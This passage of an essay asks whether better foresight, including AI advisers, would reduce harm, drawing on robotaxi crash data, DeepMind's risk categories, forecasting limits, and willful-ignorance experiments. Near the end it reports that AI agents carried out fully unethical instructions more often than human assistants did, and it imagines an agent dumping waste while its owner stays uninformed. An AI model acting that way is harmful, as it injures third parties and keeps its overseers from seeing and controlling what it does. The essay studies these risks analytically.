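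Now suppose an adviser correctly tells him before each trip whether he will hit someone. On the fatal trip he compares 0.05 × 10 million = 500,000 with 1, and slows down. On all the other trips he speeds and hits nobody. Perfect foresight removes all the harm, even though he cares no more about pedestrians than before. Knowing only the average odds, however accurately, removes none of it.

The adviser wouldn't need to be certain. This driver slows down whenever the risk is above two in a million, so telling him which trips are unusually dangerous would help a lot, for example a trip in the dark and wet just after a football match.

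This makes accidents a better case for the strong claim than pollution. The factory owner who dumps his waste already knows that this particular dumping will do harm, so he has nothing left to foresee. The share of crashes we blame on mistakes also depends on how much foresight we imagine a driver having. Perfect foresight and enough time to react would prevent almost all crashes, while the IIHS study suggests that better perception alone would prevent about a third.

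### Driverless cars so far

Waymo runs the largest driverless taxi service in the United States. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), another IIHS study and still a preprint, provides the most useful independent comparison with human drivers. Between 2021 and 2024, Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles with no human driver and had 64 crashes that were, or may have been, serious enough to report to the police. Their rate was 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas and years had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles, excluding freeways, where Waymo's driverless cars didn't yet go. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75%.

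Deciding which crashes to count was hard. For most of this period companies had to report any physical contact, however slight, whereas people leave more than half of their crashes unreported. The three researchers therefore read the companies' accounts of 736 crashes, asked whether a reasonable person would have told the police, and kept 22%. The method is subjective, but they counted every "maybe" against the driverless cars.

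Compared with human drivers, Waymo had 76% fewer crashes per mile in Phoenix and 35% fewer in San Francisco. In Austin its crash rate was 3% higher, but that figure is based on only two crashes.

Two other comparisons avoid some of these problems. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of insurance claims, which don't depend on anyone calling the police. That study also compared Waymo with newer cars that have features such as automatic braking. Waymo's *Safety Impact* page gives the company's own figures up to June 2026. Waymo adjusts the human crash rates to match the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

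| Data | Driverless miles | Comparison group | Waymo's difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police-reportable crashes, 2021–2024 | 50 million | All drivers in the same urban areas | 68% fewer crashes, 81% fewer with injuries |
| Insurance claims | 25.3 million | All drivers | 88% fewer for property damage, 92% fewer for injury |
| Insurance claims | 25.3 million | Newer cars with driver assistance | 86% fewer for property damage, 90% fewer for injury |
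| Waymo's own figures, to June 2026 | 271.3 million | Human drivers, adjusted for area | 82% fewer injury crashes, 95% fewer with serious injury or death |

The injury figures make the driving look somewhat safer than it is, because many driverless taxis are empty. About half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes had nobody inside. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) calculates that 28% of crashes involving driverless cars injured someone, against 66% of comparable human crashes. The figure for driverless cars with a passenger is 44%, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap. Having fewer people on board reduces injuries without preventing mistakes. Teoh and colleagues add that the benefit could shrink or reverse if robotaxis put more traffic on the road.

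Differences in roads may also matter. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened where the speed limit was 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human crashes. The researchers had no mileage figures by speed limit, so they couldn't adjust for this.

The 50 million miles also don't tell us much about deaths. At the human rate in the study, we would expect about one fatal crash over that distance, so Waymo's zero could easily be luck. The findings also apply only to Waymo. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that other companies don't publish their driverless mileage, so nobody outside them can work out how often their cars crash.

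Even with these caveats, a large reduction seems real, since it appears in both police data and insurance claims. It is about twice the 33% that the 2020 study estimated for better perception and sobriety, and close to the consortium's 72%. The match may be a coincidence, because the 2020 study covered more serious crashes nationwide and assumed that every car was automated. But cars that see better and also drive more cautiously should crash less than cars that only see better. Waymo's software chooses the speed, and passengers can't tell it to go faster.

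Separating the two effects would require running the same cars with the same sensors and letting riders set the speed, which no company is likely to do. Comparing Waymo with careful, sober drivers would partly separate them, but Teoh and colleagues compared it with average drivers, who include drunk, distracted and aggressive people.

Many of the remaining crashes involve other people's mistakes. In two-vehicle crashes, Waymo cars ran into the back of another vehicle twice and were hit from behind 13 times. The companies write the accounts of these crashes, which could bias the numbers. Jang found that a language model reading the accounts identified only 7 of the 26 crashes in which the recorded points of contact indicated that the automated car had hit the other vehicle. But when Jang relied on the points of contact instead, driverless cars were still hit from behind about eight times as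 often as they hit another vehicle from behind.

By Waymo's own figures, its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, while human drivers would have had 404 over the same distance. For front-to-rear crashes, the numbers are 88 and 169. A car can avoid running a red light, but it can do much less to stop a driver who is looking at a phone from hitting it from behind.

### When the AI makes the mistake

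Automated cars also make mistakes. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to IIHS, the software struggled to identify her, then failed to predict that she would cross, and then failed to carry out the right manoeuvre to avoid her.

Google DeepMind divides AI risks into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. As an example of a mistake, Shah and colleagues describe an AI system that runs a power grid. It doesn't know that a transmission line needs maintenance, so it overloads the line, burns it out and causes a blackout. The same blackout would be misuse if a saboteur had ordered it and misalignment if the system had caused it knowingly. DeepMind separates these groups because they need different remedies, and accepts that one event can belong to several of them.

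Shah and colleagues focus on severe harm, which they define as harm large enough to significantly damage humanity, and they expect mistakes to cause much less of it than misuse or misalignment. They give two reasons. A mistake has no adversary behind it, so ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, works well. The same practices have also already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely, though Shah and colleagues admit that this is partly because they set the bar for severe harm so high. They recommend making AI more capable, keeping it out of situations with extreme stakes, checking its actions with separate safety systems, and introducing it in stages.

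The first reason is a good one. Suppose a safety check on the grid misses one dangerous command in every thousand. An AI that issues a dangerous command by accident gets past the check one time in a thousand. A saboteur can study the check, find a command it misses, and use that one every time. Greater capability also tends to reduce mistakes, while it gives a hostile user or AI more means of doing harm.

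Testing catches only the mistakes that occur under test conditions. An AI might run a power grid safely through several mild summers and then fail in its first severe heatwave. Introducing the AI in stages helps if the early failures are small, but a rare condition may not occur until it is in use everywhere.

Mistakes by AI can also be less independent than mistakes by people. Suppose 1,000 cities each have a human grid operator who has a 1% chance each year of making an error that cuts the city's power. If the operators err independently, about ten cities lose power each year, and there is effectively no chance that all 1,000 do. Now suppose one AI model runs all 1,000 grids, and each year there is a 1% chance that conditions expose a flaw that cuts power in every city. The average is still ten blackouts a year, but about once a century all 1,000 cities lose power at once, so the risk of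 severe harm is much higher.

The second reason relies on the historical record, which is less comforting than it seems. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. Safety engineering had failed at that point, and the outcome depended partly on one man's scepticism. If such a mistake had killed everyone, nobody would be here to discuss the record, so the absence of a catastrophe so far is weaker evidence of safety than it would otherwise be.

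DeepMind's definitions also make mistakes look rarer, which is part of why the paper ranks them below misalignment. It defines a mistake as a short series of outputs that directly causes harm, so an AI that gave a government slightly bad economic advice for ten years wouldn't count. The paper's broad sense of "knowing" also covers a harmful bias that training has left in the system like an instinct. If the grid AI had picked up a habit of running lines too hot, DeepMind would probably say that it knew what it was doing and call the blackout misalignment.

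DeepMind's ranking seems right for an AI system that does one well-tested job with a separate safety check, but it is much less certain for a single model that runs a large part of a country's infrastructure.

### Why counting risks doesn't measure harm

The MIT AI Risk Repository is a public database of risks described in published lists of AI dangers. It doesn't measure harm, but it records whether each source presents a risk as intended or unintended. In the first version, from 2024, each group made up a little over a third of the risks, and the rest were unclear.

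The totals reflect what people have written about, so they don't show that mistakes cause about half of the harm from AI. An entry for rude chatbots counts as much as an entry for engineered pandemics, and an author who divides one danger into five adds five entries.

Unintended harm can also be known harm. The factory owner wants to save money, and he would be just as happy if his waste did the people downstream no harm. The harm is unintended in the usual sense, but he knows about it, so correcting his beliefs wouldn't stop it. Some of the risks in the unintended column could therefore remain even if every mistake were removed.

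Counts of actual incidents are more informative than counts of imagined ones, but they still need to be compared with how much the technology was used. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) compares the number of autonomous vehicle incidents with the miles such vehicles drove in California. The raw count rose slightly over time while the rate per mile fell slightly, though both trends were small enough to be chance. The average rate was 1.67 incidents per million miles, similar to the national figure of about 2.1 police-reported crashes for human drivers. The similarity doesn't mean much, though, because the incidents include near misses and software faults, and some happened outside California.

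Estimating total harm requires multiplying the amount of use by the incidents per use and the average harm per incident. A list of risks includes none of these numbers.

### How far prediction can go

Better foresight would change the behavior of the driver with *w* = 0.05 only if the adviser can tell dangerous trips from safe ones. The amount of harm a well-informed AI could prevent therefore depends partly on how predictable the world is.

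Some systems are chaotic, meaning tiny differences at the start grow exponentially. Suppose the error in a weather forecast doubles every two days. Halving the error in today's measurements then makes the forecast useful for only two more days. Measurements a thousand times better would add about 20 days, since a thousand is roughly ten doublings. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that the real atmosphere is harder to predict than this, because errors in its smallest eddies grow fastest. If he was right, forecasts have a limit of perhaps a few weeks, which neither better measurements nor greater intelligence could extend much.

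Chaos rules out only some kinds of knowledge. We can't predict whether it will rain on a particular day next year, but we do know that a flood plain will flood sooner or later, so a town that builds on one can't use chaos as an excuse for the damage.

A different problem arises when people react to a forecast. Suppose an adviser predicts how many of 12,000 drivers will drive across a bridge tomorrow, and each extra car in the forecast keeps one driver away, so that if the forecast is *x* cars, 12,000 − *x* come. If the adviser forecasts 9,000, only 3,000 come, while a forecast of 6,000 is correct. But if all the drivers stay at home whenever the forecast is above 5,000, and all of them come whenever it isn't, no forecast the adviser announces can be correct.

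An accurate forecast of harm may not be desirable. If a warning that a flood will kill a hundred people persuades them all to leave, the warning turns out false because it saved them. A forecast can also make itself true. If depositors believe a forecast that a sound bank will fail, they may withdraw their money and cause it to fail. A forecast that the bank will survive may also come true. An adviser that cared only about accuracy would have no reason to prefer the second forecast, so someone has to give it a reason to care which outcome it brings about.

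AI models have been slightly worse at forecasting than the best people. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported results from ForecastBench, its continuing test of forecasting. Superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of prediction, had an average error of 0.081, compared with 0.101 for the best AI model tested. The error is the squared difference between the forecast probability and what happened, so a perfect forecast scores 0 and always answering 50% gives 0.25. The Institute's trend suggested that AI would catch up around the end of 2026, give or take a year, but models have improved a good deal since that report, so the gap may already have closed. Even an AI that matched superforecasters would be far from knowing outcomes, because their error is well above zero.

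The philosopher James Lenman argues in *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000) that no one can know most of the consequences of what we do. He imagines a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman on a whim, which allows her distant descendant Adolf Hitler to be born. Small acts have the same kind of effect. If I delay a stranger by a minute, I may change when the stranger's next child is conceived, and therefore which child is born and what that child and its descendants do.

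One reply is that these distant effects are as likely to be good as bad, so they cancel out and we can decide by the effects we can foresee. Lenman doubts that we can assume this, since having no idea about the odds isn't the same as knowing that they are even. The philosopher Hilary Greaves defends the reply for acts such as helping someone across the road, but not for acts where we have reasons to expect large good effects and reasons to expect large bad ones. Saving many lives, for instance, changes the size of the population, which could help or hurt later generations.

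Lenman's argument is a serious problem for the strong claim, because no person or machine will ever know *all* the consequences of an action. A defender has to restrict the claim to consequences that someone could foresee. This restriction makes little difference in most cases of wrongdoing, where the victim is close by and the harm comes soon. The bandit, for example, could foresee what killing everyone else in the village would do to them.

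## What people do when they can know the harm they cause

The impartial factory owner stops dumping waste once he learns what it does downstream. But he has to read the toxicology report to learn this, and he may choose not to if he suspects what is in it. Researchers call this *willful ignorance*, declining free information about how one's action affects others. When people choose not to look at a forecast, making it more accurate can't correct their mistakes.

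### A free button that many people don't press

Most of the evidence comes from a game that Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, devised. One player chooses option A or option B, which settles how much money the chooser and an anonymous stranger get. The payoffs come in two versions:

| | Interests conflict | Interests agree |
|---|---|---|
| Option A | $6 for the chooser, $1 for the stranger | $6 for the chooser, $5 for the stranger |
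| Option B | $5 for the chooser, $5 for the stranger | $5 for the chooser, $1 for the stranger |

When people in an experiment could see that their interests conflicted with a stranger's, 74% gave up $1 so that the stranger got $4 more. Others saw only their own payoffs and knew there was an even chance of a conflict. They could click a button to find out for free. Spiekermann (2013), in *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room*, reports that 44% didn't click, and that 86% of those chose the option that paid them more. Among those in this second group whose interests did conflict, 63% chose selfishly, compared with 26% of the people who could see the conflict from the start.

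The choice rule can't explain this if each person's *w* is fixed. Taking A when interests conflict gains the chooser $1 and costs the stranger $4, so people refuse A if their *w* is above one quarter. The 74% who picked B presumably have a weight that high. If they don't click, they should take A, because it is as likely to give the stranger $4 more as $4 less. But they would do better to click, because half the time they would find that they prefer B. For an impartial chooser (*w* = 1), clicking raises the expected total for both players from $9 to $10.50. Under the rule, about 74% should therefore have clicked, but only 56% did.

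Dana and his co-authors conclude that many people share because they dislike looking unfair, to others or to themselves, rather than for the stranger's benefit. Leaving the button unpressed lets them take $6 without looking unfair. Spiekermann mentions a kinder interpretation, that some people may think fairness requires a sacrifice only when they are certain it will help. In both explanations, the same person acts as if *w* were high when the screen shows the stranger's loss and low when they must press a button to see it. Showing such people the facts therefore makes them act as if *w* were higher, as well as correcting *p* and *h*, so information has a larger effect than the simple model suggests, provided that people actually receive it.

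Some participants may have skipped the button only because clicking it took effort. Larson and Capra (2009), in a comment also called *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, replaced the button with two folders, one for people who wanted to see the stranger's payoffs and one for people who didn't, so that both choices took the same effort. They also paid people from envelopes so that even the experimenters didn't know who had chosen what. Selfish choices still rose from 22% to 78%. However, only 54 students took part, half of them as recipients, and the percentages represent two of nine choosers and seven of nine. The experiment makes laziness a less likely explanation but provides little evidence about the size of the effect.

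### How often people look away

*Ignorance by Choice* (Vu, Soraperra, Leib and colleagues, 2023) pooled 56 results from experiments in which participants could choose whether to learn how their decisions would affect others. They included 6,531 participants and 33,603 decisions. On average, 40% of participants avoided the information. Altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when participants could avoid it than when the experimenters provided it.

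Comparing these two numbers gives a rough estimate of how many people who look away would behave better if they saw the facts. The estimate assumes that everyone who avoids the information then chooses selfishly, and that those who look would have behaved the same in any case. On these assumptions, about 16 of every 40 people who look away would have been generous if they had been shown the facts, and the other 24 would have taken the money anyway. Neither assumption is exactly right, but the estimate suggests that looking away is often not what makes people selfish.

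The averages also hide a lot of variation. *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) reports that in 14 of the studies in that meta-analysis, between 16% and 73% of participants stayed ignorant, with a median of 44%. Small changes in the set-up can greatly affect how many people stay ignorant. In one of Grossman's experiments, ignorance was most common when it was the default. It fell sharply when people had to choose whether to look, and again when the information appeared unless they declined it. In another experiment, putting the decision to look and the decision about money on separate screens also reduced ignorance substantially, though an earlier comparison of the two layouts had found almost no difference. Time pressure increases ignorance.

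Some experiments find no effect. Grossman and Hua list null results from Norway, from charitable donations and from games that depend on trust. *No Moral Wiggle Room in an Experimental Corruption Game* (2021) reports another for bribery. One possible reason is that people in some settings don't see taking the largest bribe as a serious offence, so they have less need of an excuse. Willful ignorance depends on people feeling an obligation they would like to escape.

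An experiment with American political partisans supports this. Robbett, Walsh and Matthews (2024), in *Moral wiggle room and group favoritism among political partisans*, found that hiding the other person's payoff raised selfish choices by about 21 percentage points when that person supported the opposing party, and by about 32 points when they supported the same party. People who feel they owe more to their own side have more to gain from not knowing. About two thirds chose not to look at the payoff, whichever party their partner supported, but those who looked were more likely to be selfish towards an opponent. Hiding the payoffs made people treat the two groups more alike, so making the facts plain would make them more generous to everyone but also more partisan.

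### Ignorance without a selfish motive

People who look away nearly always go on to take the selfish option, but Tho Pesch, Baumert and Fiedler (2026) point out in *Evidence for multiple motivational accounts of willful ignorance in prosocial decision making* that this doesn't show they looked away in order to be selfish. Anyone who hasn't looked knows only that A pays more and has no reason to choose B, so a player who didn't look because they weren't paying attention would take A too.

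They tested this with 878 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, who came back for four sessions over ten days. Each participant made decisions in three settings, once with all the payoffs visible and once with some of them behind a button:

- *Self against charity.* Participants divided money between themselves and a charity, much as in the original game. The charity's payoff was behind the button.
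- *Charity against charity.* Participants chose between a fairer split and one that gave more money in total. They got nothing themselves, so they had no selfishness to excuse, though they could still avoid a hard choice by not looking.
- *No conflict.* One charity received a fixed amount, and the other got more under one option than under the other. Once participants had looked, there was nothing difficult to decide.

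In the first setting, 22.5% of participants declined to look, and in the second 20.4% did, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Having the option not to look shifted people's decisions by similar amounts, 12.09 and 12.52 points. Even in the third setting, 13.5% didn't look, and choices that gave a charity less money without benefiting anyone became 5.74 points more common.

The harm in this last result was an ordinary mistake, because nobody gained from the charity's loss and a click would have prevented it. It is more like a road crash than pollution, and knowledge would remove this kind of harm if people were told the consequences without having to ask.

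Because the same people made all of these decisions, tho Pesch and colleagues could sort them by what they ignored. Of those who declined to look when their own money was involved, 41% looked both when choosing between charities and when there was no conflict, which fits excuse-seeking. Another 19% looked only when there was no conflict, as people who dislike difficult choices might. A third declined to look in every setting, which suggests inattention. Some of the possible excuse-seekers were just as selfish when they could see everything, so they hardly needed an excuse. With them left out, only 21% of the people who stayed ignorant about the charity's payoff fit the usual story, in which someone is generous when forced to see it and selfish when allowed not to.

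That 21% is probably too low, since a person can dislike hard choices and also enjoy having an excuse. A looser count would ignore what people did in the other settings and include everyone who was generous with full information but, when given the choice, declined to look and then took the money. They make up about 12.5% of the sample, or roughly half of those who declined. The true share may lie between the two estimates. Tho Pesch and colleagues inferred people's motives from patterns in their choices and did not measure them directly. They also found that participants who dropped out were less generous and less conscientious than those who stayed, and that people looked more often in later sessions. Choosing not to look may therefore be more common outside the study.

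Contrary to the expected pattern, 16% of the people who avoided information at least once did so only when choosing between the two charities. They scored higher on measures of generosity than the likely excuse-seekers, and may have preferred to leave the choice between fairness and efficiency to chance.

### How much selfishness remains

The same study also gives an estimate of how much harm information removes, because it records what each person did with and without the option of ignorance. When participants divided money between themselves and a charity, they fell into four groups:

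| Behaviour | Share |
|---|---|
| Generous both times | 60.71% |
| Selfish both times | 18.97% |
| Selfish only when they could stay ignorant | 16.96% |
| Selfish only when they saw everything | 3.35% |

(The percentages fit a group of about 448 people, roughly half of the participants, presumably those whose interests turned out to conflict with the charity's.)

When people could stay ignorant, about 36% of them chose selfishly. Full information reduced this to about 22%, so roughly three fifths of the selfish choices remained. The paper's own estimate of the reduction is slightly smaller, at 12.09 percentage points, which would leave nearly two thirds.

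About a quarter of the people who were selfish only when they could stay ignorant had chosen to learn the consequences. They saw that their gain would cost the charity money and still took it, though they had been generous in the same situation on another day. Their behavior, and that of the 3.35% who did the reverse, suggests that some of the switching reflects people's changing moods rather than ignorance.

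In the original experiment, selfish choices fell from 63% to 26% with full information, so about two fifths of them remained. That proportion depends on the setting. But in both experiments the weak claim is true and the strong claim is false, because knowing more made people more generous on average, but a substantial minority still took money they knew would cost someone else more. In the original game the stranger lost $4 for every $1 the chooser gained, so the exception for harms smaller than the gain doesn't apply.

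People who know the facts can still change their minds about what is fair. Spiekermann describes an experiment by James Konow in which pairs of people stuffed the same number of envelopes at different rates of pay, which everyone knew to be arbitrary. The better-paid member of each pair then divided their joint earnings and kept 59% on average. Afterwards, the dividers split money between two strangers in the same positions. They had nothing to gain, but they still gave more to the better-paid worker. People who hadn't first divided money for themselves split it equally. The dividers had made no mistake about the consequences, but they had apparently talked themselves into a moral belief that suited them.

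### The mouse experiment

In these games the losses are a few dollars. Falk and Szech (2013), in *Morals and Markets*, asked people in Bonn to choose between money and the life of a mouse. Participants were told that "the life of a mouse is entrusted to your care" (translated in Econlib's *of mice and men*, 2013) and that the mouse was young and healthy. They also watched a video of mice suffocating slowly in poisonous gas. They then made a real choice between taking €10, in which case the mouse died in the same way, and refusing the money to save the mouse. Of the 124 people who decided alone, 45.9% took the money.

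The participants had just seen a video of what would happen, so the experiment is a small test of Pearce's idea that people do harm because they grasp another creature's pain only as an abstract fact. Nearly half of them still accepted the harm for the price of a meal. Pearce could reply that watching a mouse suffocate is very different from feeling what the mouse feels. But a forecast or report is unlikely to convey an animal's suffering much more vividly than a video does, so if a video isn't enough to prevent the harm, better forecasts and reports won't be either.

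The participants differed greatly in how much they cared. In another version of the experiment, 27.1% of people refused to let the mouse die even for €50, according to a passage from the experiment's report quoted on the web page *Markets Tempt*. Those who refused had the same information as those who would have let it die for €10.

The mice were left over from animal experiments and the laboratory would have killed them anyway, so taking the money harmed a mouse only in comparison with rescuing it. Some participants may have thought they were declining to pay for a rescue, which seems less bad than causing a death. The 45.9% figure may therefore overstate how many people would actively kill an animal for €10.

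### Do markets make people worse?

Falk and Szech were mainly interested in markets. In a second version, a seller in charge of a mouse bargained with a buyer over how to divide €20. If they agreed, both got their share and the mouse died. 72.2% of sellers were willing to accept €10 or less. Discover's *Markets Make Us Less Moral* describes a third version, in which seven buyers and nine sellers traded with one another and the figure was about 76%. Falk and Szech concluded that markets erode moral values.

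Breyer and Weimann (2014), in *Of Morals, Markets and Mice*, object that deciding alone is closer to what people do in a real market. A shopper who chooses between ordinary and fair-trade chocolate faces fixed prices and doesn't bargain with anyone. By that standard, the experiment would show that people behave better in markets. The dispute is partly over the word "market", but it also shows that the laboratory results don't transfer easily to ordinary shopping.

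They also argue that the right measure is the number of mice killed. Traders made a deal, and so killed a mouse, in 47.7% of the possible trades, almost the same as the 45.9% of people who let a mouse die when deciding alone. Falk and Szech had replied to such comparisons that a deal needs two willing people, so if bargaining had no effect, only 45.9% × 45.9%, or 21.1%, of the mice should die. But a buyer who would settle for €3 can offer €17 to a seller who would refuse €10. Because an eager trader can win over a reluctant one by giving up more of the money, 21.1% is too low.

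Their most damaging objection is that several things changed at once. Besides bargaining, the traders shared responsibility with someone else, and they made the decision ten times, with only one randomly chosen round counting. Any of these differences might have made people more willing to let the mouse die.

Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, separated bargaining from repetition. Pairs of people in Zurich could share 20 Swiss francs, or the experimenters would donate 60 francs to pay for an operation on a leprosy patient in India. In some pairs both people bargained over the money, and in others one person decided for both. Some did this once and some did it ten times. The table gives the percentage of people who would give up the donation for 10 francs or less for themselves:

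| | One round | Ten rounds, by each person's lowest price | Ten rounds, by each person's median price |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person decides | 41.2% | 69.4% | 57.1% |
| Both bargain | 41.8% | 74.5% | 56.6% |

Comparing a single decision (41.2%) with ten rounds of bargaining (74.5%) reproduces the gap in the mouse experiment. But when the number of rounds is the same, bargaining makes almost no difference. Repetition accounts for most of the gap, partly because Falk and Szech classified traders by the lowest price they accepted in ten attempts, which gives someone who wavers ten chances to be counted as selfish. Repetition still has an effect when traders are classified by their median price, but a smaller one.

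Among the people who decided ten times without bargaining, about 40% named the same price every time. They were no more selfish than people who decided once. Of the other 60%, 89.5% would have given up the donation for 10 francs or less in at least one round, but only 42.1% would have done so in every round. They learned nothing new about leprosy between rounds, so a change in their beliefs about the consequences can't explain why their prices changed. Bartling and colleagues suggest that people who have behaved well in one round may feel entitled to behave badly in the next.

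The study also shows that people can do what they know others disapprove of. Bartling and colleagues asked 62 other people how most of the group would judge someone who took 20 francs and let the donation lapse. All but one expected the group to call it socially inappropriate. Yet in the single-round version without bargaining, 62% of deciders would take some amount up to 20 francs. Like the original factory owner, someone who takes 20 francs when it costs a patient 60 causes a harm three times the gain. A few participants may have doubted that the charity would use the money well, but probably not most of them.

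### "If I don't, someone else will"

In all of these experiments, one person's refusal could save the mouse or the donation. Markets for weapons or cheap flights are different, because a seller who withdraws loses the business to a competitor. In *Morals in multi-unit markets*, Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman (2020) had groups of five buyers and five sellers trade. Each sale cancelled a donation of about €1.50 for measles vaccines. When each person could trade only one unit per round, 16% of traders tried to make deals that would earn them almost nothing. In a larger market where each person could trade three units, 32% did. When any one trader could supply or buy everything, so that nobody's refusal reduced the total number of sales, 83% did.

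The traders considered these deals about equally inappropriate in all three markets, so they had stopped acting on their view of what was right rather than changed it. Groups made up entirely of people with middling scruples behaved in the same way, so the trading wasn't all done by a few unscrupulous people. In a further test, people traded more when they thought someone else would take their place.

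If they are right, refusing would save no vaccines, and they are like Alice, who robs Bob a moment before Eve would have. An adviser that accurately predicted a competitor's behaviour would therefore confirm the excuse. But the traders in these markets also came to underestimate how moral other people were, and an adviser could correct that mistake.

Ziegler and colleagues disagree with the Zurich results on one point. They found that even in markets with one unit per trader, people were somewhat more willing to cancel donations than people who decided alone, although both groups repeated the task equally often. This may be because people who decided alone in Zurich could also earn money for a partner by giving up the donation, whereas those in Ziegler and colleagues' study weighed the donation only against money for themselves. Some of what looks like moral erosion in a trade may therefore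 be a wish not to disappoint the other trader.

### From small stakes to large ones

The choices students make with six dollars may not predict what a factory owner would do. Under the choice rule, multiplying both the gain and the harm by a million leaves the decision unchanged only if *w* stays the same, and nobody has shown that it does. A person who gives up $1 for a stranger may not give up $1 million. On the other hand, people who would happily cost a stranger $4 may refuse to poison a town.

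Avoiding knowledge of harm may also affect people's choices less when they have more to gain. *Expressive voting versus information avoidance* (2022) describes an experiment on decisions related to climate change, in which hiding the harm seemed to increase selfish choices more when the difference in payoffs was small. Perhaps people need an excuse to take a small advantage but will take a large one even when they know the harm. If so, informing people would prevent a smaller share of the most profitable harms.

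Laboratory experiments also leave out much of what restrains people in ordinary life. Participants are anonymous, break no law and will never meet the person who loses by their choice. These differences suggest that people behave better in real life than the experiments imply. But a company may have years to arrange its affairs so that its managers don't find things out, while a participant can only choose whether to press a button.

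Most of these experiments measure whether people give up money to help someone. Many people think causing an injury is worse than failing to help, so they may injure others less readily than these results suggest.

People seem to avoid learning about the harm they cause in many settings, but how often they do so may differ from one setting to another. Tho Pesch and colleagues cite studies in which people who care about animals ignore information about how farms produce meat, and people who care about the environment ignore how much their flights pollute. Neither 40% nor three fifths is a reliable estimate for companies or governments.

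### An AI adviser that volunteers the information

Suppose an AI shopping assistant shows customers how much a flight will pollute before they pay, without being asked. This moves them from the hidden version of the game to the visible one. Based on tho Pesch and colleagues' figures, about 36 people in 100 would choose selfishly if they had to ask, and about 22 if the assistant showed them. Customers who were merely inattentive would also benefit, because they would no longer have to remember to check. An AI can also look up consequences that no customer would have time to research.

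That assumes people keep using an adviser that tells them unwelcome things. A customer who prefers not to know can turn the warnings off or switch to an assistant that doesn't give them, and a company that wants to keep its customers has a reason to let them turn the warnings off. Grossman's results on defaults suggest that many people would leave the warnings on if they were on by default. But Grossman and Hua also report that people sometimes still try to avoid information when a third party may give it to them.

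How people are warned may also matter. Linh Vu, the meta-analysis's first author, argues that moralising threatens people's self-image, which gives them a reason to avoid learning about the harm they cause. She suggests making the ethical option the default instead, though she says researchers still need to test whether a less moral tone helps. An adviser could state the harm plainly and list the less harmful flight first.

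An assistant that volunteers information could occasionally make people less kind. Grossman and Hua describe a few people who avoid finding out what a good deed will cost them, apparently so that they won't be tempted not to do it. An assistant that told them the cost would defeat that strategy. Grossman and Hua call this behaviour rare and fragile, so the objection is minor.

AI agents that act for people create a more serious problem, because they give people a new way to avoid knowing what harm they cause. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) summarises experiments by Köbis and colleagues, who found that people ask for more dishonesty when they can give a machine a general goal, or examples to learn from, than when they must specify each action. The machines also carried out fully unethical instructions much more often than human assistants did. A factory owner could tell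 an AI agent to cut disposal costs by a third, never ask how, and remain comfortably unaware of where the waste went, even though the agent might have that exact information.

A developer could require the agent to report the expected harm and wait for approval before it acts. The owner would then have to choose the dumping knowingly, which should stop some owners who would otherwise have let it happen. Grossman and Hua cite an experiment by Bartling, Engl and Weber in which ignorance protected people from blame. Owners who approved the dumping after a written warning couldn't claim ignorance, so they would be easier to hold responsible.

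## When better foresight serves a harmful aim

A reliable forecast of when a street will be empty helps both a council that wants to resurface the road and a burglar. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that, whatever someone's standards are, if they are deciding alone they can't expect to do worse by those standards if they look at free information before choosing.

Suppose a burglar gains 500 from an empty house but loses 2,000 if somebody is at home and calls the police. Half of the houses are occupied, and he can't tell which. He would lose 750 on average by breaking in, so his ignorance keeps him away. With a perfect forecast, he robs only the empty houses and gains an average of 250 for each house he considers. If the residents had a forecast of his plans instead, they would lock their doors. An equally accurate forecast can therefore cause a burglary or prevent one, depending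 on who has it.

Some people want the harm itself, as the spiteful factory owner did, unlike the burglar, who has nothing against the residents. Economists have tried to find out how common such people are by running experiments in which participants can destroy one another's money.

### Paying to make other people poorer

Zizzo and Oswald (2001), in *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others’ Incomes?*, put 116 people into groups of four and let them win money by betting. The two players in each group whose surnames came first in the alphabet could bet more in each round and got a gift, so they ended up with about £11 each while the others had about £6. Everyone could then pay between 2p and 25p for each pound of other players' money they wanted to destroy. A button on the screen let them preview how their choice would change everyone's earnings, including their own.

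Nobody could gain money by destroying other players' earnings, but 62.5% of the players did it, and the average player lost almost half of their earnings. Under the choice rule, a person who pays 25p to destroy a pound of someone else's money acts with a weight on others below −0.25.

Some players might have misunderstood the game, so in about half of the sessions the experimenters also explained aloud that destroying money couldn't make anyone richer. Among the people who seemed to understand the instructions, 67% destroyed money when they hadn't heard this explanation and 58% did when they had. But the average loss was 46% of earnings without the explanation and 58% with it. Zizzo and Oswald don't regard either difference as large or clear. Still, if confusion had caused most of the destruction, the explanation should have stopped much more of it.

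Most of these players probably weren't simply spiteful. They took most from whoever was richest, and the players without gifts cared about whether the others had deserved their money. The favoured players seem to have expected an attack and retaliated in advance. The rules also made destruction free for some people, because the experimenters raised any negative balance to zero. But players who ended up with negative balances destroyed only slightly more than the rest.

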